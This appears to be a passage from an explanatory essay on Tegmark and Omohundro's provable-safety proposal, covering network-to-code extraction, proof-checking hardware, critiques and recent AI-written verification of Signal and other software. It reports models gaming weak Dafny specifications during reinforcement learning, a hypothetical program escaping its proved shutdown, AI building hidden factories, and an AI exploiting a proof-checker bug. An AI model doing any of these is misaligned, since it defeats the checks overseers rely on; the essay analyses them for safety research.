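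The proposal cites some evidence that AI was getting better at finding proofs. In 2020 an OpenAI system proved 56.5% of Metamath theorems automatically, and in 2022 a system from Meta proved 82.6%. The other example is AlphaZero, the Go program that Tegmark had admired in his 2018 talk, which also learned to search an exponentially large space. The comparison is a good one because AlphaZero could learn from its own games only when the rules determined who won, and a proof checker gives a similarly definite result for every attempt. However, most Metamath theorems come from ordinary mathematics, and proving them does not show that an AI could prove things about a large and messy piece of software.

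### Learning with a network, running ordinary code

An AI may sometimes be unable to write the tool directly. Humans can put some of what they know into words or code, and Tegmark and Omohundro note that no other species does this well. An AI might therefore need to reach human level before it could express its own knowledge this way, and some researchers think that would be too late for safety work.

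In the proposal's second method, a neural network learns the task from examples. A different AI, with full access to the trained network, then works out what it has learned and rewrites it as ordinary code. Tegmark calls this second system an AI neuroscientist. It has a large advantage over human neuroscientists because it can read the activity of every artificial neuron and the strength of every connection. This automates mechanistic interpretability, which means examining a neural network's internals to work out what it has learned and how it computes. Once the algorithm exists as code, the AI can write a proof about it and the checker can test the proof.

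The network can be discarded because it is needed for learning but not for running what was learned. A network's output changes smoothly as its internal numbers change, so a training program can calculate which way to nudge each number to reduce the error, and repeat this many times. Ordinary code can't be improved this way because changing one character in a Python program usually breaks it, so improving it by trial and error means searching through an enormous number of separate programs. But once trained, a network is only one way of organising a large parallel calculation, and Tegmark and Omohundro expect that conventional code could do the same job just as fast.

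Tegmark gave an analogy in 2025. If the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio invented a new way of flying a rocket to the space station, people would ask him to write it as code and then verify the code, rather than put him on board to steer.

This is convincing when the network has learned something that fits into a reasonably compact program, but it is less clear that a language model has. In his December 2023 talk, Tegmark predicted that most of the trillion or so parameters in a large model would store facts, so people could move the facts into a database and verify only the small part that reasons. But if the reasoning consists of millions of overlapping rules of thumb, proving anything about the extracted code might be as hard as proving it about the network.

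### Teaching a network to add

Tegmark used addition as his example on stage. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the method behind it, which Tegmark's group at MIT developed and named MIPS, for "mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis". Program synthesis means automatically writing a program from a specification or from examples.

They trained a recurrent neural network, which takes its input one step at a time. At each step it uses the current input to update a short list of numbers, its hidden state, and then computes its output from the updated list. For addition, the input at each step was one binary digit (bit) from each of two numbers, starting with the lowest digit. They searched automatically through about 75 million possible network shapes for the smallest that made no mistakes in testing, since a small network is easier to interpret.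 A hidden state of two numbers was enough for addition.

When the researchers plotted about 10,000 hidden states, the points fell into four tight clusters. Two bits have four possible combinations, so the clusters could represent two bits. One bit was the output and the other was the carry, the 1 that moves into the next column when a column adds up to more than 1. MIPS found this encoding by trying all 24 ways of matching the four combinations to the four clusters and keeping the one that led to the shortest program. This step would quickly become impossible for larger problems, because four bits would need 16 clusters, which can be labeled in about 21 trillion ways.

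With the clusters labelled, the network amounts to a table listing the next state for every combination of state and input. MIPS searches for the shortest formulas that reproduce the table. Write *b* for the carry from the previous step, and *c* and *d* for the current bits of the two numbers. The formulas it found were:

- output = *b* XOR *c* XOR *d*
- new carry = 1 if *b* + *c* + *d* > 1, and 0 otherwise

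XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 here when an odd number of the three bits are 1. Engineers call this algorithm a ripple-carry adder. It is the binary version of the column addition children learn at school.

Take 3 + 6. With the lowest bit first, 3 is 1100 and 6 is 0110. The carry starts at 0.

| Step | Carry in (*b*) | Bit of 3 (*c*) | Bit of 6 (*d*) | Output | New carry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
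| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1001. Its first bit is worth 1 and its last is worth 8, so the answer is 9.

A short argument proves that the program correctly adds numbers of any length, which testing could not do because there are infinitely many sums. At every step, *b* + *c* + *d* equals the output plus twice the new carry. There are only four possible totals to check: 0 gives output 0 and carry 0, 1 gives 1 and 0, 2 gives 0 and 1, and 3 gives 1 and 1. The new carry counts double because it moves to a column worth twice as much, so no step gains or loses anything. The output bits and the final carry must therefore add up to the true sum.

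For a formal proof, Michaud and colleagues translated the Python program into Dafny and added the necessary annotations by hand, and Dafny confirmed that the program met its specification. They write that this shows the program adds "any" binary numbers correctly, and Tegmark made the same claim in December 2023. But the published proof covers only ten-bit inputs, the numbers from 0 to 1,023. The specification requires the program to match Dafny's own ten-bit addition, which drops any carry out of the tenth column, so the verified answer to 1,023 + 1 is 0.

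A computer could test all of the roughly one million pairs of ten-bit numbers in seconds, so this proof establishes nothing that exhaustive testing could not have. A proof for numbers of any length would go beyond what testing can establish. The ten-bit proof is still useful as a working example of the whole process, from a trained network to checked code.

*Thoughts on Max Tegmark's AI verification*, a forum post about the talk, asks how anyone could prove that a program adds correctly without already knowing how to add. In this case the researchers already knew how, and compared the extracted program with an adder they trusted. If a network discovered how to do something no existing program could do, somebody would have to write down the properties a correct answer must have. The post predicts that this list would, on average, be much shorter than the program, because it is easier to say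 what counts as a right answer than how to get one.

### How far the extraction method got

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 small tasks with lists of bits or integers, such as adding the last few numbers or simulating a falling object. It solved 32. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30 when given examples of inputs and outputs and three attempts to write the program. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo missed, and GPT-4 Turbo solved 11 that MIPS missed, so together they solved 43.

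These results measure only how well MIPS can extract an algorithm, because the researchers had already excluded every task their networks could not learn perfectly. MIPS's abilities were also narrow. It extracted addition in base 2 but failed in the other bases tested, 3 to 7, even though the networks had learned all of them.

The researchers identify two main causes of failure. In some networks the hidden states were noisy or distorted, so the table MIPS built had a few wrong entries and no simple formula fitted it. A person could sometimes still guess the rule from the table. Other networks did not sort their states into clusters at all. To find the most common number in a list, for example, they used continuous quantities, while MIPS assumes that every state stands for bits or whole numbers. The second failure is more worrying for the larger plan because continuous quantities are normal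 in big networks.

Successful extraction did not always produce clear code either. To repeat the current number, MIPS wrote a program that subtracts the number from 99 and then subtracts the result from 99, which is easy to recognize as correct. But MIPS's program for adding the last seven numbers uses seven variables and constants such as 297 and 480. A person could not easily tell that it was right by reading it, so the proof would still be needed. Michaud and colleagues describe their work as a modest first step and list automatic verification among the things left to do.

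### Hardware that refuses unproved code

A proof attached to one program does not stop someone from running another program without one. Tegmark and Omohundro propose building a proof check into the hardware. A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI, would run only programs that carried a valid proof of meeting the required safety specification. The operating system could keep a record of the proofs it had checked, so that repeated checks would not slow programs down.

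"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI", a 2023 paper by Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, proposes provable contracts, in which secure hardware checks that an action meets a formal specification before a machine carries it out. Its main example is a terrorist group that wants to use AI to design a virus, have a laboratory make it, and spread it with drones. The design program would not produce the virus without a proof that it was safe for humans. GPUs would not run an uncertified design program, DNA synthesis machines would require a proof before making anything, and the drones would not fly without one. The attackers would have to get past all of these barriers. Other contracts would control changes to the rules themselves, for instance by specifying who has to vote on them.

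Tegmark and Omohundro would secure nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories first, then GPUs and the factories that make them. Chips could erase their cryptographic keys if a sensor detected tampering. They could also require short-lived digital tokens to keep running, so that a regulator could shut down every AI that depended on the tokens by no longer issuing them. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that parts of this system do not exist yet. The system would also need a global standard, because an attacker could otherwise use chips from a manufacturer that had not adopted it.

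### The argument that this is the only path

The paper's subtitle is "The only path to controllable AGI". Tegmark and Omohundro base the word "only" on the completeness theorem, which the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1929, before his better-known incompleteness theorems. Under this theorem, any statement that is true in every situation that fits a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. So if the statement "this laboratory never releases a virus" can't be proved, there is some situation that fits the axioms in which the laboratory does release one.

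Tegmark and Omohundro add that computers have finitely many states. A complete description of a finite machine rules out strange situations that fit the axioms but differ from the real machine. They conclude that a system with no safety proof must contain a flaw, that a sufficiently powerful AGI may well find it, and that a malicious one would then exploit it.

The argument works only if the axioms fully describe both the system and its surroundings. If they leave something out, the lack of a proof may show only that the description is incomplete, and an existing proof may not cover the route an attacker takes. The forum post gives the example of a program that provably shuts itself down within a day. If the proof does not cover the operating system, the program might exploit a bug there, rewrite itself and keep running. Tegmark and Omohundro accept this requirement and call for precise formal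 models of the hardware, the adversary's capabilities, and the outcomes people want and do not want. In an online comment, Omohundro describes protection against "adversaries in a specified class", which means an attacker outside that class could still succeed.

Tegmark and Omohundro also assume too quickly that if a flaw exists, it will be found. Every computer with a password has an input that lets an intruder in, namely the password. But if the password is a random string of 128 bits, an intruder would need about 10^38 guesses on average, more than any computer could make. If every system without an unconditional proof of security were doomed, their own contracts would be too, because they rely on cryptographic signatures. These signatures have the same weakness in principle, and cryptographers can prove them secure only by assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve.

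Finally, the completeness theorem puts no limit on the length of a proof, so a system could be safe even if its shortest safety proof were too long for any AI to find. Tegmark and Omohundro reasonably reply that people would not know such a system was safe. They would have to rely on beliefs and evidence, which a clever adversary can manipulate. If the formal models are accurate, this supports the claim in the paper's abstract that proof is the only path that guarantees safe and controlled AGI. Later in the paper, Tegmark and Omohundro say that proof is probably the only way to avoid existential risk. To support that stronger claim, they would also have to show that no safeguard without a proof could be good enough.

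## Objections to provable safety and the results since 2023

*Thoughts on Max Tegmark's AI verification*, a post on an online AI safety forum, was the most direct criticism of the 2023 talk. It supported having some people work on the project but said Tegmark had passed over the hardest parts. Other critics mostly responded to Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 paper. AI has since become far better at writing proofs, which answers only some of their objections.

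### Writing the specification

The forum post's writer can easily imagine a specification for a chess program, because logic can describe everything such a program deals with. "Do not harm humans" is much harder to specify, because a formal version would have to define a human in terms a computer can apply to the physical world, and nobody knows how to write that definition.

The post raises a smaller version of the problem about Tegmark's addition example. When programmers write down the properties that a program should have, they often find that they have written the program a second time. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, a set of test problems that Tegmark helped to write, avoid this for addition. They first define the value of a list of bits, with the lowest bit first. An empty list is worth 0, and any other list is worth its first bit plus twice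 the value of the rest, so 110 is worth 1 + 2 × (1 + 2 × 0) = 3. They then require, for all lists of bits *x* and *y*:

value(add(*x*, *y*)) = value(*x*) + value(*y*)

This specification doesn't mention carrying or explain how to add two rows of bits. The plus sign on the right is ordinary addition of whole numbers, which the proof language already contains. The specification also covers numbers of any length, unlike the ten-bit proof from Tegmark's group. But it must also require the answer to consist only of 0s and 1s. Otherwise a program could pass while answering 3 + 6 with a list whose single entry is 9.

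Omohundro answers the larger problem by starting with goals that people can already state. He wants to protect infrastructure from attack by AI, which requires software without security holes and hardware that does not leak secrets. For DNA synthesis machines, he would have a biosafety board list the permitted sequences. The proof would then only have to show that the machine makes nothing else, and the board would deal with the biology. The plan is sensible but narrower than the example in the 2023 paper, which required a proof that a virus design was safe for humans.

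It is also easier to specify that a program resists attack than that it does no damage elsewhere. One commenter imagined a program whose ordinary requests to a database server on the internet together trigger an unknown bug. To rule this out, a specification would have to describe every system the program might affect, including any undiscovered bugs.

Specifications can be faulty even for small programs. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of successful solutions and found that roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. AI can also learn to exploit weak specifications. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a master's thesis supervised by Tegmark, Tan (2026) trained open-source models to write verified programs in Dafny and rewarded them when the verifier accepted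 the result. Their score rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but Tan found that they often satisfied the weak wording of a task without solving the intended problem. After Tan removed the faulty tasks and let the models revise their work using the verifier's error messages, the pass rate rose from 9.7% to only 31.1%.

People could ask an AI to write the specification too, but then they would have to trust its translation. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that AI translations from plain language are usually well-formed but often do not mean what the person meant. A valid proof of the wrong statement could be worse than no proof, because it gives people a reason to stop looking for the mistake.

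### The model and the world

The forum post's example of a program that escapes its own proved shutdown illustrates a more general objection, which Andrew Dickson made in 2024. He argued that people can prove things about symbols but can only estimate what physical systems will do. He pointed to the rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that the onboard software was free of certain internal faults, but they had no proof that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of it.

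Biology is harder still. Dickson noted that in 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately minimal cell, which was close to the limit of what was possible. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to show its effects. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, said that proving DNA safe for humans would take "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing tool with about a million users, and likes formal verification. But he argues that if a proof is based on a model of the world, somebody must still show that the model is accurate. He would rather people spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

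Omohundro replied that physicists already have a complete theory of everything in ordinary experience, and that engineers have reliable models built on it. This is a weak reply, because knowing the laws does not mean that anyone can do the calculation. Another commenter pointed out that nobody can work out in detail how water freezes from quantum field theory without repeatedly consulting experiments. Omohundro's better argument is that people would be designing the systems, so they can choose designs simple enough to verify. Chip makers already follow design rules that make their products behave predictably. This could work for a lock or a chip, but nobody can redesign the human body to make it easier to model.

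Some readers thought Dickson had attacked a stronger claim than the one being proposed. One commenter accepted much of his criticism of Tegmark and Omohundro's boldest statements, but objected that building a synthesiser that provably refuses to make certain known pathogens doesn't require simulating a whole body. The objection is fair, and most of Dickson's argument does not refute this narrower proposal. However, the proposal protects people only against pathogens that somebody has thought to forbid or, with Omohundro's list of permitted sequences, against whatever the board correctly rejects.

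Experience with verified software fits both sides of this argument. *Infosec Decoded Season 6 #27* (sambowne and Spindler, April 2026) discussed lean-zip, a file-compression program whose creators had used AI agents to prove it correct. Someone then used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to test the program with unusual inputs. After 105 million runs, the tests had found two bugs in the program, but none in the verified code.

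One remedy is to verify more of the layers underneath. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how a single specialist, using a fleet of AI agents on ordinary consumer subscriptions, built a verified system in five weeks, from the application down to a chip design ready for manufacture. Teams of experts used to spend years on comparable projects. The halting example is less worrying now that a proof can include the operating system with reasonable effort, but this doesn't help with the parts of the world that nobody designed.

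### Extracting what a network knows

Another objection in the forum post was that researchers could extract only very simple algorithms from neural networks, while the networks were advancing quickly. The method behind the addition experiment solved only about half of a set of small tasks, which supports this objection. Proving something about a network directly is no easier. According to Hatfield-Dodds, even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for the tools. Verifiers may also treat the parameters as exact real numbers, but computers round them, so a proof may not hold for the network as it runs.

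Omohundro agrees that verifying large language models directly is unlikely to be practical. He would instead put a gatekeeper between the AI and the world. The AI could run any computation, but the gatekeeper would block any solution that lacked a valid proof. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* gives this idea some support, because checking an AI agent's actions as it works was the only approach in the survey demonstrably used in production. But such checks provide guarantees only one or a few steps ahead. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to a safely completed task.

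In 2025 Tegmark moved in a similar direction, putting more weight on the simplest version of the proposal, which he calls vericoding. In this version the AI writes the program and its proof directly, so no separate AI neuroscientist is needed. He still expects networks to learn things that people would want to extract. He conjectures that more intelligent systems can export more of what they know, and supports this by comparing humans with cats, which cannot write code at all.

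Two examples from biology are weak evidence for a trend. The human example is also partly discouraging, because people recognise faces and understand speech effortlessly, yet programmers failed for decades to write rules for doing either. Neural networks succeeded because nobody had to write the rules. Good vericoding scores do not test the conjecture either, since the models mostly write programs that a human programmer could have written.

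Tegmark wants verified tools to replace neural networks. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best, so people would keep using networks for those tasks and would still have to make them safe. He also thinks a powerful tool would become an agent, because somebody would run it in a simple loop, asking it for the best next action, carrying out the answer and asking again.

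Omohundro answers that an AI could solve any problem people want solved while accepting only formal specifications and returning only checked solutions. But people would still have to write formal specifications for everything they want, so the first objection still applies, and they would have to keep AI inside the system. When a commenter suggested that an AI could build its own hidden factories, Omohundro called the issue "potentially huge" and said his designs for a safe world need every AI to run on one proven infrastructure. No proof can show that every country and company will take part, so the technical proposal depends on something like the binding law that Tegmark also demanded.

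The forum post's writer also worried that success could be dangerous. If researchers could turn advanced networks into readable algorithms, other people could use those algorithms to build more powerful AI, so the writer thought the work should become secret as soon as it starts to succeed. Tegmark instead publishes benchmarks and tools openly. That is reasonable for tools that verify ordinary software, because they help defenders and reveal little about how advanced AI works, but the worry would apply if anyone extracted the algorithms of a leading model.

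### How well AI writes verified code

In the 2025 benchmark, Bursuc and colleagues gave nine language models thousands of specifications in the programming languages Dafny, Rust (with a verification tool called Verus), and Lean, which is also a proof checker. On most tasks a model had five attempts and received the error messages after each failure. The researchers screened for cheating, such as inserting a command that tells the checker to accept an unproved statement. They counted a task as solved if at least one model solved it, which gives higher figures than any single model achieved.

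| Language | Best single model | At least one of nine models | Arithmetic on long numbers (at least one model) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% | 48.4% |
| Rust with Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% | 4.8% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% | 12.9% |

The last column covers 62 tasks in each language, including the addition problem above. In Dafny and Rust, these tasks were the hardest group in the benchmark, even though Tegmark used this kind of problem as his simple example on stage.

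Tegmark often cites a second result, that success at proving existing Dafny programs correct rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. The 68% is for one model, Claude 3 Opus, while the 96% is again the share of tasks solved by at least one of several models. The best single model reached 89%, which is still a large improvement. Both results support the talk's central technical claim, that AI could take over the slow work of proving programs correct. But typical solutions were under 100 lines long, and success fell as programs got longer.

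Later work improved on these scores, but length remained a problem. In his 2026 thesis, Tan built a system that splits a Lean proof into smaller goals and repairs the failed parts, much as Tegmark and Omohundro had proposed. On a pilot set of vericoding tasks, it raised the pass rate from 46.2% to 69.2% without changing the underlying model. Results were still weak on tasks Tan took from a cryptographic library that the messaging app Signal uses.

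### Verifying Signal

Signal became the main test of whether these methods would work on software that people depend on. In 2025 Tegmark said that his group and the Beneficial AI Foundation, a non-profit he works with, were verifying Signal, and that it would be the first formally verified messaging app. In April 2026 the foundation, Signal and the organisation that develops Lean announced a joint project called Signal Shot. According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, the project aims to verify both the Signal protocol, the set of rules for encrypting messages, and the Rust code that implements it. The verification company Cryspen had already proved properties of the core of one new component, but in *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* it described a proof of the full codebase as "still some distance away".

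Google got much of the way there that November. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents proved security properties of libsignal, Signal's own implementation of the protocol. The agents worked on the compiled machine code, so the proofs do not depend on the compiler translating the Rust correctly. They proved, for example, that someone who steals a key cannot use it to read earlier messages. Human experts reviewed every specification, but the researchers wrote none of the proofs by hand. Five people finished the proof work in four weeks, according to *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats* (2026), and the agents produced about 6.5 million lines of Lean.

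The researchers also put two long-fixed vulnerabilities back into a copy of the code, and the system proved both versions insecure. This is a useful check on the specifications, because one that was too weak might have let the flawed versions pass.

In a comment on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog post *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026), a reader asked who was going to read six million lines. Nobody has to, because Lean checks them, as Tegmark promised in 2023. But people do have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of how the processor behaves, and a mistake in those lines could make the proofs misleading. They make up 0.4% of the total, but are far longer than the 300-line checker Tegmark often mentions.

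Signal is not yet a verified messaging app. The proofs cover one-to-one chats and leave out group chats, the servers and the code that generates keys. They assume that the basic cryptographic functions work as specified and that each person already holds the other's correct identity key. They also exclude attacks that infer a key from a device's timing or power use, so the second objection applies here too. Nor do they cover a thief reading messages on an unlocked phone.

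Anthropic tried proving a simpler property of many more programs. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by its researchers and the company Theorem, reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had escaped detection for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). As EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains, they show that no input under 64 megabytes, given at any of 239 specified entry points, makes the programs crash or misuse memory on a modelled computer. They do not show that the programs give the right answers. Still, attackers commonly use crashes and memory errors to get into computers, and much the same specification works for every library.

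The Signal and Anthropic projects strongly support Omohundro's advice to begin with computer security. They also show that AI can verify software that people have already written, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro had expected to design new systems with verification in mind. Neither project extracted knowledge from a neural network and turned it into code, so they don't test that part of the talk.

### Computer-checked mathematics

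Mathematics gives the clearest evidence that AI can write very long proofs. In the 1990s, Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 129 pages. Claude turned the proof into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days with limited human guidance, according to Udinmwen's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (2026).

In 2024 Omohundro cited a forecast that AI would prove theorems as well as a human with a PhD by 2026, and said this would "open the floodgates" for safety work. The forecast was right about proofs. This result does not contradict Dickson's expectation that AI would be of little help with accurate models of the physical world until it was too late. Claude also had a human proof to follow and an exact statement to prove, and someone trying to prove that an AI system is safe may have neither.

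Proofs this long also make it more important that the checker is correct. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, warns readers to run some tests before they trust Lean code written by AI. It also links to an account of a bug in Lean's kernel, the small core that checks each step. Such a bug can let a false proof through, and an AI trying hard to get its proofs accepted might find it. Lean lets people export a proof and check it with separate software, so an AI would need to exploit a flaw in each checker. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to build the check into chips would need the same precaution, because a mistake in hardware is much harder to correct.
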